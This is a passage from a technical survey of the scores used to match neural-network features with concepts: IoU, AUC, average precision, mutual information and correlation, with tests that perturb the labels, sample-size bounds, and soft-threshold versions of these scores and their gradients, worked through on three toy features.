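An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. If a unit's areas and a concept's areas are equally large, they need to share only 7.7% of that size to reach it. For a concept that covers 0.5% of the collection, this is about fifteen times the overlap expected by chance, so the match is meaningful, but more than nine tenths of the unit's firing may still fall outside the concept. The fixed share of 0.5% also limits the score for common concepts. If a concept covers 5% of the collection, no unit can get an IoU above 0.1, and if it covers more than about an eighth, even an ideal detector would fall below the threshold. Bau and colleagues report that different thresholds change the number of detectors but not the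 ranking of the networks.

They checked the labels with human raters, who looked at the image regions that activate a unit most strongly and decided whether a phrase described them. For the fifth layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels that people had written. For the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. The list of concepts probably explains much of the difference, because it has labels for only 11 colours and 47 textures. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) count 57 interpretable units in the first layer, of which 36 respond to colours and 19 to textures, in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the same method. Because the raters saw only the strongest regions, the check tests precision but not sensitivity.

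In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether the score picks out anything special about units. They replaced the 256 units of AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random perpendicular directions in the same space, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, found patterns in random directions of BERT about as often as in its neurons. The two studies used very different networks and tests. A reader of top sentences may name any pattern, while Network Dissection only counts matches with concepts fixed beforehand.

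### Rankings

A ranking score sorts the inputs by response and measures how high the positives rank. It needs no cutoff, and rescaling the feature doesn't change it. The most common is the area under the curve (AUC), where the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate for every possible cutoff. The AUC equals the chance that a random positive gets a stronger response than a random negative, counting a tie as half. A and C have an AUC of 1. For B, the response of 12 is higher than those of all four negatives, and the three zeros tie with all of them, which gives $(4 + 12 \times \tfrac12)/16 = 0.625$.

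The AUC depends only on the order of the responses, so C would still get a perfect score if it responded with 2.001 to positives and 2 to negatives. Like the mean gap, the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can make a feature look more specific than it is when the concept is rare. For a feature that only outputs yes or no, the AUC is $(1 + s - q)/2$, where $s$ is the sensitivity and $q$ the false-positive rate. The feature with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.01 therefore has an AUC of 0.945, even when the concept is so rare that 92% of the feature's firings are wrong.

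Unlike AUC, average precision depends on how rare the positives are. Researchers also use it to search networks for units that match a concept. To compute it, one goes down the sorted list, notes at each positive what share of the inputs so far are positives, and averages these shares. A and C again score 1. B scores 0.625 if inputs with equal responses enter the list together, which matches its AUC by coincidence. Adding 36 more negatives with a response of zero leaves B's AUC at 0.625 but lowers its average precision to 0.32.

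Mutual information measures how much knowing the response reduces uncertainty about the label:

$$I = \sum_{f,\,c} P(f,c)\,\log_2 \frac{P(f,c)}{P(f)\,P(c)}.$$

For A and C, the response determines the label, so the mutual information is 1 bit. For B it is 0.14 bits, because the seven responses of zero leave the label almost as uncertain as before. Mutual information does not depend even on the order of the responses, so a feature that fires on everything except the concept also gets a full bit. It is therefore not strictly a contrastive score unless one also checks the direction of the effect. Its maximum also depends on the base rate, and is only about 0.011 bits for a concept that occurs in one input out of a thousand. Continuous responses must first be sorted into bins.

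| Score | A | B | C | Changes if the feature is rescaled? | Changes with the base rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gap | 2 | 3 | 3 | yes | no |
| Gap divided by spread within groups | undefined | 0.82 | undefined | no | no |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.38 | 1 | no | yes |
| Selectivity index | 1 | 1 | 0.43 | no | no |
| IoU, cutoff at 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| F1, cutoff at 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
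| Sensitivity minus false-positive rate, cutoff at 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | yes | no |
| AUC | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | no | no |
| Average precision | 1 | 0.625 | 1 | no | yes |
| Mutual information (bits) | 1 | 0.14 | 1 | no | yes |

### Testing the scores by altering the labels

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng propose two tests of the scores themselves. They start with a neuron and the concept that fits it best. In the missing labels test, they remove the concept label from a random half of the inputs that have it. In the extra labels test, they add the label to random inputs that lack it until twice as many inputs have it. Either change makes the labels a worse description of the neuron, so a sound score should fall. They count how often the score falls by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

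They ran the tests on 18 scores in eight settings, with image classifiers and with OpenAI's early GPT-2 language models. In most settings they used output neurons, whose concept is known because training assigned it. They also simulated ideal neurons that match a concept exactly, for concepts that occur in anything from half of the inputs to one in ten thousand. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of the neurons in all of these tests. The table gives the average results on real networks for the scores discussed here. (The paper treats the neuron's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction, so it uses "precision" for what is here sensitivity, and "recall" for precision.)

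| Score | Falls when half the labels are missing | Falls when the labels are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Mean gap | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Sensitivity minus false-positive rate | 64.2% | 99.5% |
| AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Average precision | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |

Correlation, IoU and F1 pass, as do two scores not in the table: cosine similarity and a version of average precision that swaps the roles of neuron and label. The usual form of average precision narrowly fails in the simulations. If nearly half of the inputs have the concept, doubling the labels makes almost every input a positive, so any ranking has high precision.

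The mean gap, the AUC and sensitivity minus false-positive rate all fail on rare concepts because false positives can be a large share of the inputs a neuron fires on but a tiny share of the negatives. For example, consider an ideal neuron for a concept that occurs in one input out of a thousand. If half the labels are deleted, the neuron still fires on every remaining positive, but it also fires on the inputs that lost their label, which make up only 0.05% of the negatives. Precision drops from 100% to 50%, while sensitivity minus false-positive rate only drops from 1 to 0.9995. These scores don't have this problem on balanced data.

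This matters for measuring specificity because a polysemantic neuron can produce the same pattern as a neuron whose concept has lost half its labels. Both fire on a labelled group and on an equally common unlabelled group. If both groups are rare, the mean gap and the AUC barely distinguish the polysemantic neuron from a monosemantic one. The general contrastive objective has the same defect when $\lambda = 1$, but when $\lambda$ is the number of negatives per positive, the score in the example drops from 1 to 0.

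Insensitivity to missing labels can also be useful. Some researchers generate positives with an image or text generator and take negatives from an ordinary collection without checking whether the concept occurs there, so some of the negatives are unlabelled positives. A score that barely changes when labels are missing is safer for such data, and most studies that work this way use the AUC or the mean gap. Oikarinen and colleagues accept this reasoning but advise against relying on these scores alone.

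The way researchers sample inputs can make an otherwise good score unreliable. Automated tests of neuron descriptions often take half their inputs from a feature's strongest responses and half at random. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons when the number of labels doubled, because half the inputs came from the strongest responses, where extra labels on other inputs make no difference.

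Random deletions are an artificial way to make a concept too narrow or too broad, so Oikarinen and colleagues also tested real broader and narrower concepts on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They replaced a class with its broader category, or a category with its largest subclass, and the same scores passed. Their treatment of hidden neurons seems a more important problem. Nobody knows the true concept for these neurons, so they treated the concept with the highest IoU as correct, which may favour IoU and F1. Passing is also a low requirement, because a score that falls when the labels get worse may still be unreliable for judging which of two features is better.

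Their second experiment comes closer to answering that question. They scored every pairing of neuron and concept in ten settings with known concepts, and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. Averaged over the settings, correlation did best with 0.88, followed by IoU and F1 with 0.81, the AUC with 0.76, the mean gap with 0.70 and average precision with 0.69. The result for the mean gap varied widely between settings. It was 0.999 for the thousand classes of ImageNet, but 0.19 after the researchers added 400 neurons for broader categories. The likely reason for the drop is that a neuron for dogs also has a large mean gap for poodles, because other dogs are a small part of the negatives.

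Cosine similarity came second with 0.87. But when Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every response in one of the networks, its result for that network fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other scores stayed the same. They recommend correlation instead. Their evidence comes mostly from output neurons, and they caution that hidden neurons may behave differently.

### How many examples a score needs

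A score from a sample of inputs is only an estimate of the score on all inputs. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out how far off it can be when one compares a neuron with every concept in a list and picks the best match. If the list has $K$ concepts and the inputs are a random sample, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every estimate is within

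$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2m}}$$

of its true value. The chosen concept's true score is then at most $2r$ below that of the best concept in the list. The number $m$ is the effective sample size, and it depends on the score. For accuracy, the share of inputs on which feature and label agree, it is the whole sample. For sensitivity it is only the number of positives, for precision the number of firings, and for IoU the number of inputs that have the concept or make the feature fire. For the AUC it is the sample size times $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is close to the number of positives if the concept is rare.

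For a concept that occurs in 50 of 50,000 images, with a thousand candidate concepts and $\delta = 0.05$, the error bound for sensitivity and for the AUC is about 0.33, which guarantees very little. For the precision of a neuron that fires on 5% of the images, the bound is about 0.05. Sensitivity would need about 2,100 positives to reach the same bound. These are worst-case bounds and typical errors are smaller, but in simulations by Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, estimates of sensitivity and the AUC for a rare concept were also much less reliable than those of precision and IoU.

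Accuracy has the smallest errors of all the scores, but that is not a reason to use it. In the rare-concept simulation, the feature fires on 5% of inputs and the concept occurs in 0.1%. Fewer than 2% of the firings are correct, yet the accuracy is 95%, and a feature that never fires would get 99.9%. The many inputs without the concept dominate accuracy, which is largely why it is easy to estimate and is also why it fails both label tests.

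The same reasoning should apply when the concept is fixed and the search runs over features, with $K$ as the number of candidates. Because $K$ is inside a logarithm, a large dictionary raises the bound only slightly, and the shortage of positives is the main obstacle. With 50 positives, going from a thousand candidates to 131,072 raises the bound from 0.33 to 0.39.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng also estimate how uncertain a label is. They draw 100 new samples from the original one, with replacement, find the best concept for the neuron in each, and collect the most frequent concepts until these account for 95 of the 100 draws. On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the most frequent concept was the best match in 79% of the draws with Network Dissection and 67% with CLIP-Dissect. On a newer network, ConvNeXt-Base, it was the best match in only 28% and 54%, so a label from a single run of Network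 Dissection on that network would often change with a different sample.

They prove a lower bound on the probability that the resulting set contains the right concept. The proof assumes that the right concept is in the list and that its true score exceeds every other by some margin. For a margin of 0.1 in sensitivity, the formula again requires about 2,100 positives to bring the chance of error in a single draw down to 5%, and with 50 positives it gives no guarantee. The proof also treats the draws as independent trials, which seems too optimistic because they all come from the same original sample and share whatever is unusual about it.

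### Why cutoffs and rankings give no useful gradient

Improving a feature by gradient descent relies on how the score changes when a response changes slightly. With a hard cutoff, the score usually doesn't change. Suppose the cutoff is 3 and Feature A's responses to positives are all 2. Its sensitivity is zero, stays at zero if the responses rise to 2.9, and jumps to 1 once they pass 3. The slope is zero on both sides of the jump and undefined at the jump itself, so gradient descent on this score won't strengthen A's responses. Setting the cutoff at a fixed share of the inputs doesn't help, because the counts still change only when one input overtakes another.

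Scores based on rankings are flat for the same reason. The AUC is a sum of yes-or-no comparisons between pairs of inputs, and average precision also depends only on the order of the inputs. If Feature B's activation on one of its missed positives rose from 0 to 0.001, that input would rank above all four negatives and the AUC would jump from 0.625 to 0.75. A further rise from 0.001 to 11 would not change the AUC.

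The mean gap does have a gradient, but not a very helpful one. In the toy example, its slope is ¼ for every positive, whatever the response. Raising B's response of 12 to 13 increases the score as much as raising one of its zeros to 1, so the gradient doesn't favour the positives that B misses. Replacing the hard step with a sigmoid gives a more useful score, which gains most from raising responses near the cutoff and little from raising those far above it.

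## How a soft threshold makes the score differentiable

A hard cutoff turns a response $a$ into 1 if it lies above the threshold $\theta$ and into 0 if it lies below. A soft threshold replaces the jump with a smooth gate:

$$s(a) = \sigma\left(\frac{a-\theta}{\tau}\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A response at the threshold gets the value ½. The temperature $\tau$ sets how gradual the rise is. The gate equals 0.12 when the response is $2\tau$ below the threshold and 0.88 when it is $2\tau$ above.

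With this gate as the response function, the general contrastive objective becomes the soft score

$$S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x\in P} s\big(f(x)\big) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} s\big(f(x)\big).$$

As $\tau$ approaches zero, the gate approaches the hard step, so the first average approaches the sensitivity and the second approaches the false-positive rate. With $\lambda = 1$, the soft score therefore approaches sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. Forecasters call this difference the true skill statistic. *Weighted Score-Oriented Losses for Temporally Localized Event Prediction* (Legnaro, Guastavino and Marchetti, 2026) uses a smooth version of it to train networks that detect events in time series.

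The table gives the soft score for each of the three toy features, with $\theta = 1$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 1$. Feature A responds with 2 to every positive and 0 to every negative. Feature B responds with 12 to one positive and 0 to everything else, and Feature C responds with 5 to positives and 2 to negatives.

| | Gate on positives | Gate on negatives | Soft score | Hard score, cutoff at 1 | Mean gap |
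|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 1 | 2 |
| Feature B | 1.00 once, 0.12 three times | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 3 |
| Feature C | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 3 |

A ranks last by mean gap but first by soft score. B loses its advantage because the gate never exceeds 1, so a response of 12 can't make up for three missed positives. C scores low because its responses to negatives are also above the threshold.

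### An average over cutoffs

The gate can also be read as a probability. Legnaro and colleagues replace the fixed cutoff with a random one. The chance that the random cutoff lies below a response is a smooth function of that response, and adding up these chances gives the expected number of true or false positives. If the cutoff follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve with slightly heavy tails) with centre $\theta$ and scale $\tau$, the chance is exactly $s(a)$. The soft score is therefore the hard score averaged over cutoffs near $\theta$. For example, A has a hard score of 1 for any cutoff between 0 and 2, and 0 for any other. A random cutoff falls between 0 and 2 with probability 0.76, which is A's soft score. C separates the groups perfectly for cutoffs between 2 and 5, but only 12% of the cutoffs fall in that range.

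The mean gap weights all cutoffs equally. It equals the area under the hard score over the whole range of cutoffs, which is $1 \times 2$ for A, $\tfrac14 \times 12$ for B and $1 \times 3$ for C. B does well because its mediocre score of 0.25 extends over a very long range of cutoffs. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) proves a related result for classifiers that output probabilities. If the cutoff is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the expected loss equals the average absolute difference between output and label. When both classes count equally, that average is $(1 - \text{mean gap})/2$.

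The temperature $\tau$ determines where the soft score falls between these two extremes. For small $u$, $\sigma(u)$ is close to $\tfrac12 + u/4$, so at a very high temperature the soft score with $\lambda = 1$ is close to the mean gap divided by $4\tau$. At a very low temperature, the soft score is the hard score.

Some published losses are equivalent to this score. Legnaro and colleagues apply a uniformly random cutoff to the output of a final sigmoid. Their version of the true skill statistic is the mean output on positive examples minus the mean output on negative examples, which is the soft score of the sigmoid's input with $\theta = 0$ and $\tau = 1$. *Operational solar flare forecasting via video-based deep learning* (2022) also uses the true skill statistic with a uniform cutoff for training.

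### Learning the threshold

A threshold of $\theta = 1$ suits Feature A but not Feature C. Raising $\theta$ to 3.5, halfway between C's two response levels, increases C's soft score from 0.12 to 0.91 but reduces A's to 0.05. With the best threshold for each feature, C scores 0.91, A 0.76 and B 0.25.

With a fixed threshold near zero, the score measures whether the feature is inactive on negatives, while with a learned threshold it measures whether some response level separates positives from negatives. A high score with a learned threshold therefore supports only a claim about responses above that level. C overtakes A under the learned threshold because its levels are 3 apart and A's are 2 apart. For a feature with one response to all positives and another to all negatives, the best soft score is $\tanh(\text{gap}/4\tau)$, which is close to 1 when the gap is much larger than the temperature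 $\tau$.

When the feature is also being trained, the choice of a fixed $\theta$ matters less, because training can adapt the feature to the threshold. *Multiclass threshold-based classification* (Marchetti, Legnaro and Guastavino, 2025) describes this effect for losses that draw the cutoff at random from a chosen distribution. After training, the best cutoff is likely to lie where that distribution is concentrated.

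### The gradient

Suppose the feature is a direction $v$, so that its response to an input with activation vector $h$ is $a = v \cdot h$. The derivative of $\sigma(u)$ is $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, and dividing by $\tau$ inside the gate brings out a factor of $1/\tau$. The slope of the gate is therefore

$$k = \frac{ds}{da} = \frac{s(1-s)}{\tau}.$$

Changing $v$ changes $a$ in proportion to $h$, so by the chain rule

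$$\nabla_v S = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} k_i h_i - \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N} k_j h_j.$$

Each step of gradient ascent thus adds the activations of positives to $v$ and subtracts those of negatives, weighting each example by its slope $k$. The slope is largest at the threshold, where it is $1/(4\tau)$, and drops towards zero on both sides. For Feature B at $\theta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the slope is 0.21 for each of the three missed positives and less than a billionth for the positive with a response of 12. The mean gap gives all four the same weight.

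The threshold has a gradient too:

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \theta} = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P} k_i + \frac{\lambda}{|N|}\sum_{j\in N} k_j.$$

The score's derivative with respect to the threshold is zero when the soft threshold function's average slope over the positives equals $\lambda$ times its average slope over the negatives. If $\lambda$ is the number of negatives per positive and the temperature is low, this happens when a response at the threshold is equally likely to come from a positive or a negative.

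When a neuron or latent has a ReLU that outputs zero for a missed positive, the ReLU's slope is also zero there, so no gradient from that example reaches the weights, however soft the gate is. Applying the gate to the ReLU's input avoids this.

### Temperature

Only examples near the threshold affect a step noticeably, and the temperature determines how near they must be. When $\theta = 1$, a missed positive with a response of 0 has a slope of 0.21 at $\tau = 0.5$ but only 0.0005 at $\tau = 0.1$. If each step raised this response by a tenth of its current slope, it would reach the threshold after about 28 steps at the higher temperature and about 2,200 at the lower one.

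Very high temperatures are no better, because they flatten the gate everywhere. For an example at distance $d$ from the threshold, the gate's slope is largest when $\tau$ is about $0.65d$, so no single temperature is best for all examples.

Han, Moniz and Chawla (2024), in *AnyLoss*, show that a gate can be too soft or too sharp. They apply a sigmoid gate with threshold 0.5 and sharpness $L = 1/\tau$ to a classifier's output probability. With $L = 1$ the network learned poorly. This gate only ranges from 0.38 to 0.62 for outputs between 0 and 1, so even perfect outputs get a bad score. The network learned better with $L = 5$ and better still with $L = 10$, but with $L = 100$ it abruptly stopped learning. At that sharpness the computer rounds some gate values to exactly 0 or 1, where the slope is zero.

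They settled on $L = 73$, close to the largest value that avoids such rounding. Even so, the slope can be too small to be useful. A positive with an output of 0.1 has a slope of about $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$. The method presumably works because the outputs of an untrained network tend to start near 0.5, where the gate is steep. A direction whose outputs start far from the threshold on most positives would not have this advantage.

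A common compromise, called annealing, is to lower the temperature $\tau$ during training. One starts with a $\tau$ about as large as the spread of the responses, so that most examples have some influence, and multiplies it by a number slightly below 1 after each step. The early steps bring missed positives closer to the threshold. Later steps mostly affect borderline cases, and by the end the soft score is close to the hard one. If the temperature drops too quickly, examples on the wrong side of the threshold get stuck there. Han and colleagues compared only fixed values of $L$, so their experiments don't show how much annealing would help.

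High temperatures cause a separate problem for rare concepts. At $\theta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, the gate outputs 0.12 for an input with no response. This is harmless when $\lambda = 1$, but not when the concept occurs in one input out of a thousand and $\lambda = 999$. A feature that responds with 2 to every positive and 0 to every negative then has a soft score of $0.88 - 999 \times 0.119 \approx -118$, although its hard score is a perfect 1. At $\tau = 0.1$ its soft score is 0.95, but the gate then has almost no slope for a missed positive with a response of 0.

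Subtracting $s(0)$ from every gate value corrects the score's value but not its gradient, which for a direction would still mostly push down negatives that were already below the threshold. In *Bridging the Gap*, Tsoi, Candon and colleagues (2020) instead use a gate made of three straight segments, for classifiers with outputs between 0 and 1. It is exactly 0 at an output of 0 and exactly 1 at an output of 1, steep around the threshold, and shallow but never flat elsewhere. They report comparable results with this gate and with a sigmoid.

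### The scale shortcut

Doubling both the direction $v$ and the threshold $\theta$ leaves every response on the same side of the threshold, so the feature separates positives from negatives no better than before. But Feature A's soft score rises from 0.76 to 0.96, because its responses are now 4 and 0 with a threshold of 2, twice as far from the threshold in units of $\tau$. Doubling $v$ and $\theta$ together has the same effect as halving the temperature $\tau$, because only the ratio of the length of $v$ to $\tau$ matters.

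Once a direction separates the groups reasonably well, gradient ascent can often raise the score most easily by making $v$ longer. This raises the score without really improving the separation, and it sharpens the gate, so the remaining errors lose their gradient. The growth in $v$ also defeats any planned schedule for the temperature. For existing neurons, the same effect favours those with large typical responses.

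The usual solution is to keep the length of $v$ at 1, either by rescaling it after every step or by computing the response as $v \cdot h/\lVert v \rVert$. This stops a single direction from growing, but it doesn't make different directions fully comparable. Activations usually vary much more along some directions than others, and the gate is effectively sharper along directions with more variation.

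Standardising the responses, by subtracting the feature's average over a fixed collection of inputs and dividing by the standard deviation, deals with that problem. But the standard deviation depends on how often the feature fires. If a feature fires with the same strength on one input in a thousand and is silent on the rest, its standardised response when it fires is $\sqrt{999}$, or about 32, whether the original response was 2 or 200. A threshold of 1 and a temperature of 0.5 would then amount to a hard cutoff. For rare concepts, one could instead divide by the typical size of the feature's responses when it fires.

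After fixing the scale, the temperature affects not only how fast training goes but also which feature is best. With the best threshold for each, A beats B by 0.76 to 0.25 at $\tau = 0.5$, but at $\tau = 3$ B is ahead by 0.19 to 0.17. Lee, Chang and Sohn (2024), in *Analysis of Using Sigmoid Loss for Contrastive Learning*, prove a more dramatic result for contrastive representation learning with embeddings of length 1. If the sharpness of their loss is too low, the best possible arrangement has the two embeddings of each matching pair pointing in opposite directions, which is the reverse of what the training is for. (They call the sharpness "temperature", although it multiplies the similarity instead of dividing it.)

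### Logistic and hinge loss

The logistic loss, also known as binary cross-entropy, is the standard loss for training a classifier. It uses the same sigmoid but takes its logarithm, so the loss is $-\log s$ for a positive and $-\log(1-s)$ for a negative. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, is $\max(0, 1-u)$ for a positive and $\max(0, 1+u)$ for a negative, where $u = (a-\theta)/\tau$. The table compares how strongly each objective pushes up the response to a positive, again with $\theta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$.

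| Response to a positive | Soft score | Logistic loss | Hinge loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 0.000000004 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0 | 0.21 | 1.76 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 12 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |

Under all three losses, positives far above the threshold contribute little or no gradient. Positives far below it contribute a full-strength gradient under the logistic and hinge losses but almost none under the soft score, so the soft score is a poor choice when the initial direction is bad. The logistic and hinge losses are also convex in $v$ and $\theta$, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a solution that is only locally best, which is not guaranteed for the soft score.

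The standard losses also have some theoretical support as substitutes for counting errors. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (2017) notes that the hinge loss is never smaller than the number of errors made by a hard cutoff at $\theta$. It also notes that the hinge loss is consistent, meaning that minimising it also minimises the error rate, given enough data and a flexible enough model. A linear direction is not a flexible model, though, and the error rate isn't always what one wants to minimise.

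The soft score does better when some of the labels are wrong. A text about Korean cooking with the label "chess" may lie far below the threshold for any good chess feature. The logistic loss nevertheless keeps pushing the feature towards it, whereas the soft score ignores it. With $\lambda = 1$ there is also an exact result. Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the supposed positives are really random negatives, and a fraction $\beta$ of the supposed negatives are really random positives. Writing $\bar s_P$ and $\bar s_N$ for the average gate values of the true groups, the score becomes

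$$\big[(1-\alpha)\bar s_P + \alpha \bar s_N\big] - \big[(1-\beta)\bar s_N + \beta \bar s_P\big] = (1-\alpha-\beta)(\bar s_P - \bar s_N).$$

The errors shrink every feature's score by the same factor, so the best feature stays the best as long as $\alpha + \beta$ is below 1. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021) gives the general condition for losses that $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ must be constant. The sigmoid meets this condition because $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$, but the logistic and hinge losses don't. With any other $\lambda$, wrong labels also change the balance between positives and negatives, so the result no longer holds. The result also requires the wrong labels to be random, but in practice annotators are more likely to confuse chess with draughts than with cooking.

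(What Lee and colleagues call the "sigmoid loss" is also a logistic loss, since it takes the logarithm of the sigmoid. It applies to pairs of embeddings and not to the responses of a single feature.)

### Smooth F1 and IoU

The gate makes any score based on counts differentiable. One replaces the number of true positives with the sum of the gate values over positives, and the number of false positives with their sum over negatives. Bénédict, Koops and colleagues (2021), in *sigmoidF1*, use these soft counts in the formula for F1:

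$$\widetilde{F_1} = \frac{2\,\widetilde{TP}}{2\,\widetilde{TP} + \widetilde{FP} + \widetilde{FN}}, \qquad \widetilde{\text{IoU}} = \frac{\widetilde{TP}}{\widetilde{TP} + \widetilde{FP} + \widetilde{FN}}.$$

The second formula is the equivalent for intersection over union, which many papers call the Jaccard index. For the toy features at $\theta = 1$ and $\tau = 0.5$, both smooth scores keep the order of the hard ones:

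| | F1 | Smooth F1 | IoU | Smooth IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 1 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Feature B | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Feature C | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

These scores have no $\lambda$ to choose, because the current IoU determines the weight of false positives relative to true positives. A small rise in the gate value of a positive raises the smooth IoU by $1/(|P| + \widetilde{FP})$ times that rise. The same rise for a negative lowers it by that amount multiplied by the current IoU. So when the IoU is 0.05, a false positive lowers the score a twentieth as much as a true positive raises it, and as the IoU approaches 1, the two effects approach the same size. A soft score has the same balance when $\lambda$ is the IoU times the number of negatives per positive. Smooth F1 does too, since F1 depends only on the IoU.

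An experiment by Tsoi and colleagues, who trained classifiers on smooth accuracy and on smooth F1, suggests that this is useful for rare concepts. Accuracy rises and falls with the soft score when $\lambda$ is the number of negatives per positive, so it penalises false positives at the full rate from the start. On mammography data with 2.3% positives, networks trained on smooth accuracy reached an accuracy of 0.97 but an F1 of 0.00, the score of a network that never predicts a positive. On credit card fraud data with 0.17% positives, their average F1 was 0.62, with a standard deviation of 0.33 between runs. Networks trained on smooth F1 reached an F1 of 0.63 on the mammography data and 0.83 on the fraud data. A feature that starts out with many false positives apparently needs a lenient penalty at first, because otherwise the quickest way to improve its score is to stop firing altogether.

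Smooth F1 isn't an average over examples, so its value on a small batch is a biased estimate of its value on all the data. Bénédict and colleagues write that the whole dataset would ideally be a single batch, but they use batches of 256. For a concept that occurs in one input out of a thousand, about 77% of such batches contain no positives, and in those batches smooth F1 and its gradient are zero whatever the feature does. The soft score avoids both problems if one draws positives and negatives separately, because it consists of two ordinary averages.

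Bénédict and colleagues also tried putting a network's raw outputs into the F1 formula without a gate, but this was unstable in some runs. Raw outputs have no upper or lower limits, so a single example can dominate the sums, just as Feature B's response of 12 dominates its mean gap.

There are alternatives to smoothing the counts. *Principled Algorithms for Optimizing Generalized Metrics in Binary Classification* (2025) places F1 and the Jaccard index in a family of scores that are ratios of two linear functions of the counts. According to the paper, existing algorithms for these scores rely heavily on the form of the best possible classifier.

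### Smooth AUC

The AUC compares every positive with every negative. Its smooth version applies a sigmoid to the difference between the two responses:

$$\widetilde{\text{AUC}} = \frac{1}{|P||N|}\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in N}\sigma\left(\frac{a_i-a_j}{\tau}\right).$$

There is no threshold to choose or learn. At $\tau = 0.5$, Feature A scores 0.98, B scores 0.625 and C scores 0.998. The ordinary AUC gives 1, 0.625 and 1. The positives that B misses tie with all the negatives, and the sigmoid is steepest at ties, so the gradient concentrates on those positives.

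Statisticians have used this approach to combine medical measurements into a single test, which is the same problem as finding a direction. *A distribution-free smoothed combination method of biomarkers to improve diagnostic accuracy* (2019) extends the approach from two groups of patients to several. According to the paper, a fixed smoothing width of 1 gives a biased approximation, which improves as the width shrinks towards zero.

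Smooth AUC also tolerates random label errors. A mislabelled example creates pairs in which both inputs really belong to the same group. These pairs occur equally often in either order, so their scores average ½ for every feature, because $\sigma(u)+\sigma(-u) = 1$. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) proves that training on the corrupted labels therefore has the same optimum as training on clean ones.

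The number of pairs can be very large, so one usually has to sample them. Like the AUC, smooth AUC is also insensitive to false positives when the concept is rare. Tsoi and colleagues tried two AUC losses in training, one based on soft counts at many thresholds and an earlier one based on pairs. Neither did consistently better than the logistic loss, even when measured by the AUC. On a dataset about conversations at a party, the soft-count loss reached an AUC of 0.57, the pairwise loss 0.50, and the logistic loss 0.78.

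### Hard thresholds with soft gradients

Another option, called a straight-through gradient, keeps the hard cutoff in the score and uses the smooth gate only for the gradient. The program computes the score with the true step, then uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step's slope when it works backwards to the weights.

For a contrastive score with a fixed $\lambda$, this gives exactly the same gradient steps as the soft score. The score is a weighted sum of gate values with constant weights, so its gradient depends only on the gates' slopes, which are unchanged. Only the reported score changes, which avoids absurd values like the −118 above. For F1 and IoU the steps differ, because each example's weight depends on the counts, which are now hard.

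JumpReLU autoencoders, such as those in Gemma Scope, learn their thresholds this way. A JumpReLU latent passes on its input unchanged if it exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and outputs zero otherwise. The training loss penalises the number of latents that fire, instead of using the L1 penalty of older autoencoders. A small change in $\theta$ doesn't change that number, so training treats the step as having a slope of $1/\varepsilon$ when the input is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the threshold, and zero elsewhere. Only inputs inside this window can move the threshold. A narrow window contains few inputs, which makes the gradient noisy, but a wide one makes the gradient a less accurate guide to what happens at the threshold.

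### The other "soft thresholding"

In sparse coding and signal processing, "soft thresholding" means something else. It refers to the shrinkage operator, which moves a number towards zero by a fixed amount $t$ and sets it to zero if it is smaller than that:

$$\text{shrink}(a) = \text{sign}(a)\,\max(|a| - t,\, 0).$$

The soft threshold of $a$ is the value of $z$ that minimises $\tfrac12(z-a)^2 + t|z|$, so it is closely related to the L1 penalty of sparse autoencoders. With $t = 1$, it turns 0.5 into 0, 2 into 1 and 12 into 11. For positive numbers, it is the same as a ReLU with a negative offset.

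The shrinkage operator outputs a reduced response, while the gate outputs a degree of firing between 0 and 1. They produce very different contrastive scores. With shrinkage as the response function, A scores 1, B 2.75 and C 3, so A ranks last, as it does with the mean gap. JumpReLU uses neither operation, since it leaves responses above the threshold unchanged.

### How closely smooth scores track hard ones

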